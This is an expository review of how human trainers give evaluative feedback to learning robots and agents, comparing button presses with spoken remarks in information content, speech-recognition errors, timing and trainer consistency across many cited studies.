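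For a press, the options are +1 and −1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan ground +1 to the run that the robot performed and −1 to the run that the trainer expected, following the finding of MacGlashan and colleagues that people judge an agent relative to its past behaviour. Under this model, a trainer with very high expectations gives the agent much less information per press. Suppose the mug trainer is perfectly consistent but expects a faultless trip. After a trip that contains her culprit, she always presses the negative button. After a trip that doesn't, she presses either button at random, because the run was exactly as good as the one she expected. A press after a trip with two faults then yields only 0.31 bits, down from 1. It yields the full bit again if she expects something in between, such as a trip that clips the corner of the laptop, because a harmless trip is then better than she expected.

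For language, the paper considers instructions such as "Avoid the rug", which it grounds to all the trajectories that comply, each equally likely. It doesn't cover praise or criticism, but a complaint can be grounded the same way. "Passing over the laptop is bad" can stand for every trip that avoids the laptop. If the laptop is the problem, those trips have an average reward of 0. The complaint "too fast" stands for all the slow trips, and if half of them cross the laptop, their average reward is −½. A consistent trainer therefore complains about the laptop, and the agent gains 2 bits.

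A remark is informative partly because the user chose it over other things she could have said. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* uses this in training. Its training procedure is based on the assumption that the change a user asks for would help more than the changes requested in other remarks, drawn from a stored collection. One remark therefore supplies many comparisons.

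The weak point is that the designer usually has to guess the set of options. Suppose the program assumes that the trainer could have named any of the four faults, and she says only "not good". The program may infer that something outside its list is bothering her, but she may not have known that the robot understood the word "laptop". Jeon, Milli and Dragan acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a wrong reward. The same risk applies to their proposal that an agent should also learn from which kind of feedback a person chose to give. A trainer who presses a button when the program assumes she could have spoken may have nothing more specific to say, or she may be unable to speak at that moment.

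Once feedback has a probability model, an agent can compute the expected information gain of each kind and ask for the best one. The formula can also account for how much of the trainer's time each kind takes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan tried a version of this in simulated grid worlds, with demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations were better early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the same scheme to ratings, where the options are the numbers in a range, and to descriptions, where a person assigns a value to chosen states and actions.

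### Measured comparisons

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measure how much uncertainty about the reward weights each kind of feedback leaves. Each item of feedback rules out some combinations of weights, and they measure the volume of those that remain. (If all combinations were equally likely at the start, halving the volume is a gain of 1 bit.) Their simulated teachers made no mistakes and gave 1 to 20 items of feedback about a small grid world with two features. Demonstrations left the least uncertainty at every number of items, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Comparisons left almost as little as demonstrations at 15 to 20 items, and less than demonstrations when feedback was unlimited.

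An emergency stop is the closest of these to a negative press. Emergency stops and comparisons are both choices between two options, so neither can carry more than 1 bit, yet comparisons left much less doubt. This is because an emergency stop shows only that the rest of this run would have been worse than standing still, so repeated stops soon become redundant, whereas a comparison can be between any two runs. Emergency stops can still teach the agent more when the comparisons aren't chosen carefully. In a grid world with lava, randomly chosen pairs of runs rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, and emergency stops taught the agent more.

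Larian and colleagues also prove that some doubt can remain however much feedback a trainer gives in one environment. Suppose the desk is so cramped that the arm reaches full speed only above the laptop. Full speed and being above the laptop then always occur together, and neither presses nor comparisons can separate them. The proof covers feedback that compares runs, but a trainer who says "it's the laptop" can separate the two features. When an algorithm chose the environments and the feedback, it needed an average of 4.9 environments with demonstrations, 6.9 with corrections or comparisons, and 8.9 with emergency stops.

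Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, measured what people's comments on named features add to binary choices. About 450 people made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and about as many made 20 choices between films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what it seemed to reveal, such as a liking for emotional depth. They could keep or remove each statement, or move it along a five-level scale. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a model predicted choices it had not learned from:

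| | Keep or remove | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Films | −0.7 | +2.6 |

The small loss for films could easily be chance. The gains from comments were largest after a few choices, and choices alone then caught up, much as presses do in the mug example. Even without comments, restricting the model to a sensible list of named features improved accuracy over an equally short list of random directions in the data, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. A good list of features therefore helped more than people's comments on it. In every condition, including the one where accuracy did not improve, participants preferred the profile that used their comments, so a trainer's feeling that the agent understands her is a poor measure of what it has learned.

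These participants only had to react to statements on a screen, whereas a trainer who speaks has to identify the fault herself. *Seq@K* (2026) shows how much this ability matters by testing language-model agents that retry a task after feedback. On one benchmark graded against a written rubric, telling agents only that their attempt had failed raised scores by an average of 1 point over independent retries, across six models. Written critiques repaired many more faults when the critic had seen the rubric, but otherwise helped no more than retries did.

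The same binary feedback was far more useful to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 than to DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen3 Coder Flash, because Sonnet could work out for itself why its code had failed. On two coding benchmarks, the feedback raised Sonnet's score by 17 to 26 points over independent retries. For the other two models, the difference was at most 3.3 points.

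## What misheard and late speech costs

The bit counts so far apply only if every press and every word reaches the agent intact. A button press only has to close a switch, but a spoken remark has to pass through a speech detector, a recogniser, a sentiment analyser or language model, a list of features and a rule for assigning credit, any of which can fail.

### From mouth to reward

| What fails | Example with the mug robot | What the agent receives |
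|---|---|---|
| Speech detection | The detector takes a muttered "too fast" for background noise | nothing |
| Word recognition | "Mind the tilt" becomes "mind the till" | nothing, or some other remark |
| Negation | "Not good" becomes "good" | praise instead of criticism |
| Sentiment | "Great, you've spilled it" scores as positive | praise instead of criticism |
| Feature matching | "You nearly hit my lap" matches the laptop | a complaint about the wrong feature |
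| Timing | "No!" arrives once the arm has left the laptop | criticism of the safe part of the trip |

A speech detector's failures are easy to overlook because they leave no wrong text. For *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, who work for a company that makes dictation software, streamed recorded dictation to eleven recognition systems at the speed of live speech. In one test, they used a detector to remove apparent silence before the audio reached Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser. Errors on whispered English rose from 10.1 to 51.4 per cent. That test used 16 messages from one speaker, but the same set-up got 42.9 per cent of words wrong on whispers from 107 speakers. With another model, Qwen3-ASR, relaxing the detector's settings cut missing words from 32.2 to 5.7 per cent without adding errors on ordinary speech. A designer whose robot ignores muttered complaints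 should check the detector before replacing the recogniser.

Two of the commercial systems also cut three or more words off the end of 4 of the 16 whispered messages. Such a cut could turn "fine until it went over the laptop" into "fine until it went", which a sentiment analyser would probably score as praise.

A speech recogniser can also transcribe words that nobody said. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced words in 40.3 per cent of about 301,000 runs on audio without speech. If the arm's microphone is always on, the recogniser could transcribe the whine of the motors as "good".

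Button presses can also go wrong. The trainer's thumb may slip, she may press after the next action has begun, or she may hold the remote upside down and swap the two keys for a whole session. Swapped keys reverse every judgement, but they are easier to correct than occasional slips because an agent that detects the swap can reverse all the judgements back. In Advise, a trainer who is wrong 95 per cent of the time is as informative as one who is right 95 per cent of the time, if the agent knows which she is.

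### Lost remarks and wrong ones

In the mug example, exactly one of four equally likely faults bothers the trainer, so a remark that names it carries 2 bits of information. The recogniser in the table-balancing study missed 14 per cent of its test phrases. If the system drops the same share of remarks and gets the rest right, each remark carries 0.86 × 2 = 1.72 bits on average.

Now suppose that the system never drops a remark but names the right feature only with probability a, and that its errors fall evenly on the other three. The information per remark is

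I = 2 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a) / 3)

| Signal | Bits |
|---|---|
| Remark, no errors | 2 |
| Remark, 14% dropped and the rest right | 1.72 |
| Remark, always answered, 80% right | 0.96 |
| Press, 5% wrong | 0.71 |
| Remark, always answered, 70% right | 0.64 |

If the system gets a fifth of the remarks wrong, the agent loses more than half of the information in them, whereas dropping a seventh loses only a seventh. The agent can detect a missing remark but can't distinguish a wrong one from a right one, so it has to discount every remark it receives. A remark is therefore more informative than a button press only if the system names the right feature more than about 72.5 per cent of the time.

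This break-even point assumes that the agent knows the error rates and that errors are independent, and the 5 per cent error rate for presses is a guess. The comparison also uses the most informative trip for each signal, which has two faults for the press and all four for the remark. On the two-fault trip, the trainer can only say "laptop", "speed" or "fine", and if the system confuses these three evenly, it needs about 83 per cent accuracy to match the press. If we also count time, with ten-second trips, one-second presses and four-second remarks, the two signals carry equal information per minute when the system is about 78.5 per cent accurate.

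#### Asking before learning

The robot can check what it heard by asking, for example, "The laptop?" and having the trainer answer yes or no with a button. If the robot hears 80 per cent of remarks correctly, checking raises the information per remark from 0.96 bits to 1.68, or to 1.45 if 5 per cent of the answers are wrong. Even with those wrong answers and another four seconds for each check, the rate rises from 4.1 to 4.8 bits a minute. At 95 per cent accuracy, the rate falls from 7.0 to 6.0 bits a minute, because almost all the questions are about remarks the robot had already heard correctly. It would do better to ask only when it is unsure.

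Misheard words are hard to detect. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) compares two ways of spotting them in a spoken dialogue system. A check based on the model's own confidence found 41.57 per cent of the errors, and a trained detector found 52.26 per cent at the same rate of false alarms. Suppose the trained detector did as well on whole remarks and also flagged one correct remark in ten. If the robot discarded every flagged remark, the average would rise only from 0.96 to 1.05 bits. If it instead asked about each flagged remark and always understood the reply, the average would be 1.42 bits, and the robot would ask about fewer than one remark in five.

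The question can also be about the specific words that may have been misheard. In an example from *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), the recogniser transcribes "We have the number buttons, I guess". The system asks what came before "the number", the speaker answers "Leave out", and the corrected sentence means nearly the opposite. For robots in aged care, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends confirming safety-critical actions, having a tablet as a fallback, and favouring short words such as "yes", "no" and "stop".

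### What current recognisers get right

General-purpose speech recognisers do poorly on short utterances. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven recognisers, including Whisper, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, on recordings of real people. On English utterances of fewer than six words, word error ranged from 38.7 to 73.9 per cent, while human listeners averaged 4.7 per cent on samples from the benchmark. They suggest that short clips contain little sound, so the model guesses a likely continuation, and that developers often remove very short clips from training data.

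| Condition (English) | Words wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clear read speech | 4.1%, average of seven systems | Tay and colleagues |
| The same speech at a simulated 4 to 16 metres | 15.8%, average | Tay and colleagues |
| Non-native accents | 2.2–6.8% | Tay and colleagues |
| Children | 18.2–29.4% | Tay and colleagues |
| Fewer than six words | 38.7–73.9% | Tay and colleagues |
| Distant microphone, other people talking | 38.7–94.9% | Mansoor and colleagues |

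The errors in the last two rows would affect an agent in different ways. With a distant microphone and other voices, most errors were missing words, so many remarks would be lost. On short utterances, the recognisers often invented text, so the agent could receive a wrong remark. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) assessed four recognisers for use with robots and also found invented text on single words. The worst results came from children with a cleft lip and palate, so those results overstate the problem for most speakers.

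Accents cause fewer speech recognition errors in English than they once did. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues measured word error rates of 5.9 to 10.5 per cent on accented speech, compared with 19 to 31 per cent on noisy recordings. The English results don't hold for other languages, though. Tay and colleagues tested systems on regional varieties of Mandarin and found error rates from 7.5 to 62.5 per cent.

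Error rates on children's speech depend heavily on the child's age and on what the recogniser was trained on. In *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), a medium-sized Whisper model got 39.1 per cent of words wrong for ages 4 to 7 and 13.5 per cent for ages 8 to 10. A model fine-tuned on children's speech got 9.0 and 7.3 per cent wrong. Choosing a different recogniser can help even without extra training. On one set of children's recordings in *KIRA* (2026), the error was 38.12 per cent with Whisper-Large-v3 and 13.88 per cent with Parakeet. Fine-tuning Parakeet reduced its error to 8.84 per cent.

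#### The robot's own noise

There is less evidence on motor noise. Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition*, write that this noise comes from motors, fans and drivetrains in robot arms and wheeled robots, and also from footsteps in legged ones. An arm is probably louder when it moves fast, which is when a trainer would say "too fast".

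Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, put a microphone array on the head of a mobile robot and demonstrated it at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. Their software enhanced the speech, removed the robot's own voice, and adjusted its listening direction when the robot turned. This was a proof of concept, conducted in Japanese. In *The Talking Robot* (2026), Whisper's character error rate was 5.4 per cent when speech was 10 decibels stronger than the noise, but 35.8 per cent when the two were equally strong. The speech was synthetic and the noise artificial, so the exact figures may not hold for a person beside a robot, but the gap between them suggests that moving the microphone from the robot to the trainer's collar could greatly reduce errors.

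A limited vocabulary also helps. *Automatic recognition of child speech for robotic applications in noisy environments* (2016) reported that a museum robot recognised over 90 per cent of children's fluent utterances that used only words in its vocabulary. A limited vocabulary may reconcile the advice to use short words with the poor results on short utterances, because "stop" is much easier to pick out from a list of ten words than from the whole of English.

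### Why word error rate is a poor guide

None of these percentages can go straight into the break-even calculation. Word error rate is

(substituted words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

and it counts every word equally. If "That was not good" becomes "That was good", the error rate is 25 per cent and the verdict is the opposite of what the trainer meant. If "Um, passing over the, uh, laptop is bad" loses its "um", its "uh" and its "the", the rate is 37.5 per cent and the agent still learns about the laptop. Whether the figure is above or below 27.5 per cent therefore says little about whether a remark beats a press.

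A recogniser can also add a negation. Tay and colleagues give the example of "no I can" becoming "no I can't".

Researchers have proposed several measures that give more weight to meaning. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) compares the meaning of whole sentences. It scores the change from "it is lovely" to "it is not" as an error of 0.67, compared with a word-based score of 0.33. *Beyond WER* (2026) counts the medical conversations in which a finding has gained or lost a negation, such as when "no fever" becomes "fever". *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses the share of utterances whose meaning was not preserved. *SMART* (2026) labels individual errors by whether they alter the meaning.

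The most useful count for a feedback channel is how many remarks come out right, lost, reversed, or matched to the wrong feature. A designer can get this count by recording trainers as they make remarks beside the moving robot. A hundred remarks are enough for a first look, but if 80 of them come out right, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true figure could be below break-even. Four hundred remarks would halve the margin.

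An older result shows why separate groups are needed. Janssens, Verhelst and colleagues (2024), in *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that the best recogniser they tested got 60.3 per cent of children's sentences right, ignoring small grammatical differences. A remark naming a feature would still carry 1.2 bits if the remaining sentences were lost, but only 0.4 bits if they were all misheard as naming a wrong feature.

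### Remarks that arrive late

A remark takes time to think of, to say and to process. The open-ended answers to the question-asking robot suggested that finding the words may take several seconds. The short English utterances that Tay and colleagues used lasted 1.2 seconds on average. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, the median delay between the end of speech and the final text was 313 to 760 milliseconds, depending on the system.

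Suppose the trainer needs no time to find her words and starts speaking as quickly as she would press a key, 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the fault. The text reaches the learning program 1.7 to 2.6 seconds after the fault. TAMER's window for key presses would credit the remark to whatever the agent was doing 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the text arrived, which is 1.1 to 2.4 seconds after the fault, or roughly 7 to 16 steps in Mountain Car. The arm may have passed the laptop by then, and the program would penalise it for moving away.

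Most of this error disappears if the program records when the trainer started to speak and counts back from that moment. Some systems make that difficult. The robot in *How a Social Robot's Vocalization Affects Children's Speech, Learning, and Interaction* (Wright, Kothiyal and colleagues) listened in blocks of four seconds. If such a system stores only the time each block ended, a remark from the start of a block will appear nearly four seconds late.

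Timing individual words is less reliable. In *Toward Real Time Word Based Prosody Recognition*, a commercial recogniser marked the beginnings and ends of words in speech to a robot. Its marks agreed with a human transcriber's for 34.0 seconds, missed 14.4 seconds of speech and included 15.7 seconds that did not belong to the word. An error on one word often shifted the marks for later words. The start of the whole utterance is therefore a safer reference point than the start of a word within it, such as "laptop".

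Trainers still need time to think before they speak, and that time varies. If a trainer may start speaking anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after the fault, a step of 0.15 seconds gets at most 7.5 per cent of the credit, compared with 37.5 per cent for a key press, so each remark provides much less information about any one step. A window that covers only past steps also fails when people speak before the robot has finished acting, as they did with the robotic dinosaur.

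Naming a feature can make up for some of the delay. If the trainer says "over the laptop", the program can search its log for the moments when the mug was over the laptop, so the exact time of the remark hardly matters. The program can't do this with "No!", which doesn't name a feature. If each trip counts as one action and the arm waits before starting the next, a two-second delay causes no problem for either kind of remark.

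### Learning when some feedback is wrong

Random errors more often slow learning than cause the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. If the channel reverses a fifth of evaluations at random, an action that deserves +1 receives an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and one that deserves −1 receives an average of −0.6. TAMER's predictions move closer to zero, but the better action still ranks higher. This fits the navigation study, in which misrecognised words delayed learning but did not prevent it.

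Speech recognition errors are often systematic, though. Suppose the trainer dislikes tilting and speed equally, but says "not good" about tilting and "bad" about speed. If the recogniser misses half of her "not"s, tilting gets an average score of 0 and speed gets −1. The arm will learn to tilt the mug rather than hurry, and more remarks of the same kind won't correct it. An accent can have a similar effect, because a recogniser that mishears a person's "laptop" once will probably mishear it again.

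Dropped remarks can mislead an agent that learns from silence. If a trainer usually criticises mistakes and seldom praises, her silence might normally mean an 82 per cent chance that the action was right. If the system drops 14 per cent of her remarks, that chance falls to 74 per cent, and an agent that doesn't know about the drops will be too confident. The robot that Wright and colleagues built gave a generic reply when speech matched no keyword. A trainer who gets a reply such as "I didn't understand" can at least repeat herself.

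#### Estimating reliability

Advise, SABL and the model of feedback as a choice each need a number for the trainer's reliability. That reliability is worth measuring, because simulations with Advise showed that a badly chosen number can waste most of the feedback.

One simple way is to show the trainer the same clips twice. If her verdicts are correct with probability C and the errors are independent, the two verdicts agree with probability

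A = C² + (1 − C)²

so that, for a trainer who is right more often than not,

C = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If they agree on 68 per cent of clips, C is 0.8. The formula works for both spoken evaluations and button presses, but it overestimates C when the same mistake recurs, because two identical mistakes count as agreement.

An agent can also judge whether an individual remark is plausible. Suppose it has heard one complaint about the laptop, with a sentiment of −10, and uses the more cautious noise variance of 25, so it estimates the laptop weight at −5. It then hears praise for moving over the laptop, with a sentiment of +10. If the system loses a "not" in 5 per cent of remarks, Bayes' rule gives a 43 per cent chance that it lost one here. The trainer may also have changed her mind, or the first remark may have been the misheard one. The agent therefore shouldn't flip the sign on its own, but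 it has good reason to ask the trainer what she meant.

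## How much work each channel is, and how consistently people use it

Asking the trainer what she meant adds work that a count of bits per minute doesn't measure, and people can tire of it. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz in which an agent asked its human teachers a stream of questions. Some teachers reported that the questions made them "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching.

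### Where the effort goes

After each trip by the mug-carrying arm, the trainer has to decide whether she liked it, which takes the same work whichever channel she uses. With a scale, she also has to decide how much she liked it. If she speaks in her own words, she has to choose what to mention and how to put it. Finding the words seems to be the slow part, judging by the open-ended answers in *ProCompNav*.

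Pressing buttons is easy enough to keep up over long sessions. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train Tetris-playing TAMER agents with two keys. Pressing a key repeatedly strengthened the feedback, up to 4 in either direction. In one group, the ten most successful trainers gave feedback on more than 80 per cent of placements over a stretch of 640 pieces, or more than 500 times each. At one second per press, giving feedback 500 times takes about eight minutes. Spoken remarks of four seconds each would take over half an hour, though a trainer who said only "good" or "bad" would need much less. Nobody in this experiment gave spoken feedback, so it doesn't show how long trainers would have kept speaking.

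*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) compared structured feedback with free text. Sixty-two people watched six videos of a robot arm making a salad, each about 20 seconds long. For each video, 32 people chose between good-or-bad buttons and a menu of instructions such as "move to left" or "open gripper". The other 30 typed feedback in their own words. Everyone also marked the part of the video their feedback was about. The typing group rated their interface as more expressive, but the data were inconclusive about whether the groups differed on ease of use.

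This is the closest these studies come to comparing the effort of the two channels, and it involved no speech. None of the researchers had people judge the same behaviour by voice and by key under the same conditions, so their results can't show how much longer a spoken evaluation takes, how much more thought it needs, or which channel tires people sooner. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) asked people who had trained agents by voice about frustration, but not about tiredness.

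### What people do with buttons

Trainers use an evaluation channel to say what they want next, as Sophie's trainers did in the cake-baking experiment when they rewarded empty bowls and trays. Thomaz and colleagues also found that, for 8 of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the messages about a particular object concerned the one Sophie had just used, even though the instructions had described the messages as feedback. A program that applies all such messages to the last action will reward or punish many actions that the trainer wasn't thinking about.

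Button users also lean towards praise. On average, 69.8 per cent of the messages to Sophie were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the agent's improvement doesn't fully explain the lean. Knox and colleagues found that praise outweighed criticism in every condition of their Tetris experiments. Bignold and colleagues, whose participants trained a Mountain Car agent with two keys, found that 66.22 per cent of presses were positive. They treat anything above 50 per cent as bias, but that threshold is right only if the agent acts correctly half the time.

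Several of Sophie's trainers said they believed she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that trainers may also have favored praise because criticism appeared to have no effect. Sophie's learning algorithm adjusted its estimates without any visible reaction, so a trainer who sent a negative message could easily think Sophie had ignored it. The researchers proposed that the agent should respond to criticism by undoing its last action where possible, for example by putting down what it has just picked up.

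The lean towards praise only slightly reduces how much information the feedback can carry. A two-valued signal that is positive 69.8 per cent of the time can carry 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The lean is a bigger problem for an agent that adds up praise as reward, because it can gain by repeating whatever the trainer praises.

#### Who punishes and who stays silent

Some trainers respond to nearly everything, while others respond only when they are pleased. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues sorted training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones. In all three studies, trainers had to teach a cartoon character to run towards approaching objects. The researchers recruited people for the first two partly through dog-training communities,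 and paid online workers to take part in the third.

| Trainer usually responds to | First two studies | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| right and wrong actions | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| right actions only | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| wrong actions only | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| neither | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The character's appearance seems to have had little effect on how people gave feedback. The third study used a dog, a robot, a snake or a plain arrow, and the share of sessions with both kinds of feedback stayed between 83 and 88 per cent. Using a dog in the first two studies therefore probably didn't make people much more reluctant to punish it. Experience of training dogs seems to matter more. In the first study, people with some experience tended to reward right actions and ignore wrong ones, while people with none tended to respond to both. The online workers earned a bonus if the agent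 learned the task, which may have encouraged them to give more feedback.

A designer therefore can't assume that silence means what it meant in another study. Among the dog trainers it often meant "wrong", while among the online workers it was too rare to mean much. Algorithms such as I-SABL infer each trainer's habit from her button presses. Most trainers keep to one habit. In the first study, 122 of 144 sessions (84.7 per cent) ended with the strategy they had begun with. The most common change was from only rewarding to both rewarding and punishing.

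#### When feedback thins out

Loftin and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues' finding that trainers leave more actions without feedback as training goes on. Thomaz and colleagues expected the same, but their participants' rate of feedback rose over the first three quarters of training. The overall average was 0.77 messages per action. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working, even though the agent, Sophie, didn't react at once. The Tetris trainers in the original TAMER study, by contrast, mostly stopped once they saw no way to improve the agent. Trainers may give feedback for as long as they think it helps.

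A drop in feedback may mean that the trainer is satisfied, is tired or has lost hope, and the button presses alone don't show which. Loftin and colleagues had participants press a separate button when they considered the training complete, which at least identifies the satisfied trainers.

Knox and colleagues tried to keep trainers pressing by making the agent misbehave. Whenever feedback became less frequent, the agent became more likely to choose a placement it predicted the trainer would dislike. Across all participants, this didn't significantly increase feedback, and the agents learned to play worse than those that always chose the placement they rated highest. Feedback did seem to increase among trainers whose agents played well, but the evidence is weak. The researchers selected these groups of 10 to 16 people by their results, and the difference did not reach the usual threshold for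 significance. Since misbehaving annoys trainers and has not made agents learn better, designers have reason to hesitate before using it.

Changing the instructions is a simpler way to influence the amount of feedback. In their first experiment, Knox and colleagues told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the second, they told people to press if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent, and people pressed less often. Some participants in the first experiment knew the agent was learning from them, while others believed they were critiquing a recording. Both groups gave similar amounts of feedback and trained agents of similar quality. The data were more than four times as likely under the hypothesis that the two roles had the same effect as under the alternative the researchers tested.

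### What people do with their voices

Kim and colleagues found that people who spoke to the robotic dinosaur adjusted their remarks to the learner's history and commented before an action ended. The dog-training ratings and the hints to Sophie showed that trainers also do both without speech, so replacing a microphone with buttons won't remove either problem.

The emotional tone of the remarks to the dinosaur is more specific to speech. Trainers can show how strongly they feel with repeated presses, as in the Tetris experiments, or with a slider, but then they have to choose a number. The tone was spontaneous, so it probably took little extra effort. But it is hard to use as a grade, because it may depend on what the learner did before. For example, the trainer of the mug robot may respond to the first clean trip after six spills with an ecstatic "yes!" and to an identical trip the next day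 with "good".

Trainers who use words may also encourage a learner that has just failed. When the salad robot failed to grip a cup of tomatoes, one of its teachers typed "you'll get it next time". A sentiment analyser would probably score that as praise and reward the robot for missing the cup. There is little reason to expect less encouragement from trainers who speak instead of typing.

### How a robot's mistakes change the feedback

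In the salad experiment, four of the six videos showed mistakes. The robot poured from an empty cup, missed the tomatoes, dropped onion outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. In both groups, people marked a shorter stretch of video when the robot had made a mistake. People who had buttons and a menu also marked shorter stretches for mistakes they thought were more severe. Feedback on mistakes was therefore timed more precisely, which makes credit assignment easier.

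The same group mostly used the good-or-bad buttons for successes and switched to instructions for mistakes, though they pressed "bad" more often for the dishwasher pods than for other mistakes. One participant explained that the problem with the pods was a missing concept rather than a wrong movement, and that it was hard to teach with a series of instructions. The instructions covered only movements, so people couldn't use them to convey that the pods weren't food. If people had been able to name the relevant feature, they would not have had to resort to pressing "bad".

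The typing group wrote longer comments about mistakes than about successes. Many of the comments about mistakes described only what had gone wrong, for example that the robot had spilled onions or that dishwasher pods don't belong in a salad. Huang and colleagues see this as a shortcoming, because such comments don't explain how to do better. That is true for a robot that learns actions directly, but one that estimates reward weights and then plans its own movements needs information about what the trainer dislikes, which these comments provide.

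People also spent more time on mistakes than on successes, but only in the group with buttons and a menu. The typing group showed no measurable difference, perhaps because people who had to write a comment each time couldn't give successes a quick "good". Everyone watched recordings of a robot that didn't learn during the session, so the results may not apply to a trainer who sees the same mistake repeatedly.

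### The same score twice

If the trainer gives a trip 7 out of 10 today, a consistent trainer would give an identical trip 7 tomorrow. A standard measure of this is the correlation between two rounds of scores for the same behaviour. If her opinion of the trips varies with variance σᵥ² and her scores for any single trip vary with variance σₑ², the correlation is

ρ = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

For example, if the standard deviation is 2 points for her opinions and 1 point for her repeated scores, ρ is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

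The results of *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, by Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, suggest an answer, although the study did not run this test. A robot played Set, a card game in which the player looks for three cards that are all alike or all different on each of four properties, such as colour and shape. Thirty-six people, who could see the solution, typed a score from 1 to 10 after each of the robot's 34 attempts. The researchers scripted the attempts to vary how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution and how many of the four properties followed the rules.

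For each participant, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the score from these two counts. On average, the formulas explained 84 per cent of the variation in a person's scores. If the rest were all inconsistency, ρ would be about 0.84. ρ could be higher, because the formulas also miss anything else that a person weighs consistently. But much of the fit comes from the easy distinction between success and failure. Successful attempts scored 9.87 on average and failed ones 4.20, and that gap alone explains about 57 per cent of the variation in the pooled scores. People may be less consistent when comparing failures, which is where an agent most needs grades.

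The participants agreed much less with each other. Nine of them gave credit only for cards from the solution, seven only for properties that followed the rules, and 20 for both. To test whether this mattered, Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to score millions of simulated attempts, and trained a neural network on each set of scores. The networks found the solution on between 3.2 and 100 per cent of new boards, averaging 62.9 per cent. Some scoring rules were therefore nearly useless to this learner, even though all 36 people had the same goal and scored in a regular way. Part of the gap may be due to what people gave credit for. The number of rule-following properties depends only on the three chosen cards, while the number of correct cards depends on where the solution lies on the board, which is harder for a network to work out. Familiarity with machine learning or with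 the game made no significant difference.

A designer who wants graded feedback should therefore check that the trainer's scores depend on something the agent can sense, as well as that they are consistent. Suppose two people both want the mug to arrive safely, but one takes off points for how far it tilted, which the arm can sense, and the other for how worried she felt, which it can't. Even if both score reliably, the arm will learn much more from the first.

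Comparisons avoid some of these problems. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, had people teach a real robot to play cup-and-ball. Some gave each attempt a star rating, and others said which of two attempts was better. The robot learned faster from the comparisons. The two versions used different learning algorithms, but a follow-up study traced the gap to the quality of people's feedback. Participants' experience of the two systems did not differ significantly, so people may not notice that they are worse at grading than at comparing. A trainer can make comparisons aloud by saying "better than last time", as long as the program can identify which trip she means.

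The repeated clips used to measure a trainer's reliability can also show whether her standard shifts with the agent's recent behaviour, if each clip appears once after a poor trip and once after a good one. If she regularly scores clips higher after the poor trip, a program can correct for the shift. If her scores differ without a pattern, the program can only average them. The same test works for spoken grades, where it would also show whether she uses "good" and "excellent" as different grades or interchangeably.

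### Speaking, or having more to say

People who enjoy training by voice might like speaking itself, or they might like being able to say things they couldn't with a button. Two experiments kept the input device the same and changed what people could tell the agent. In Krening and Feigh's experiment, participants used speech to teach two agents to rescue an injured person in a computer game while avoiding radiation. One agent learned from praise and criticism through the Advise method, with a speech recogniser and a sentiment analyser to interpret the remarks. The other took instructions and followed each one for a while. Bignold and colleagues had people train a Mountain Car agent using keys. One group judged the agent's last action, and the other told it which way to accelerate next.

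| | Krening and Feigh | Bignold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Device in both conditions | microphone | two keys |
| Evaluation | praise or criticism in any words | agree or disagree |
| Instruction | "up", "down", "left" or "right" | left or right |
| Participants | 24, who each trained both agents | 10 per condition |
| Amount of feedback | no clear difference | over twice as many steps with instructions |

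People trained two agents by speech, instructing one and criticising the other. They found the instructed agent less frustrating, more intelligent, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input and better at doing what they intended. They also finished training it sooner. Speaking can't explain the difference, because they spoke to both agents. A larger vocabulary can't explain it either, because the instructed agent understood only four words, while people could criticise the other in any words they liked.

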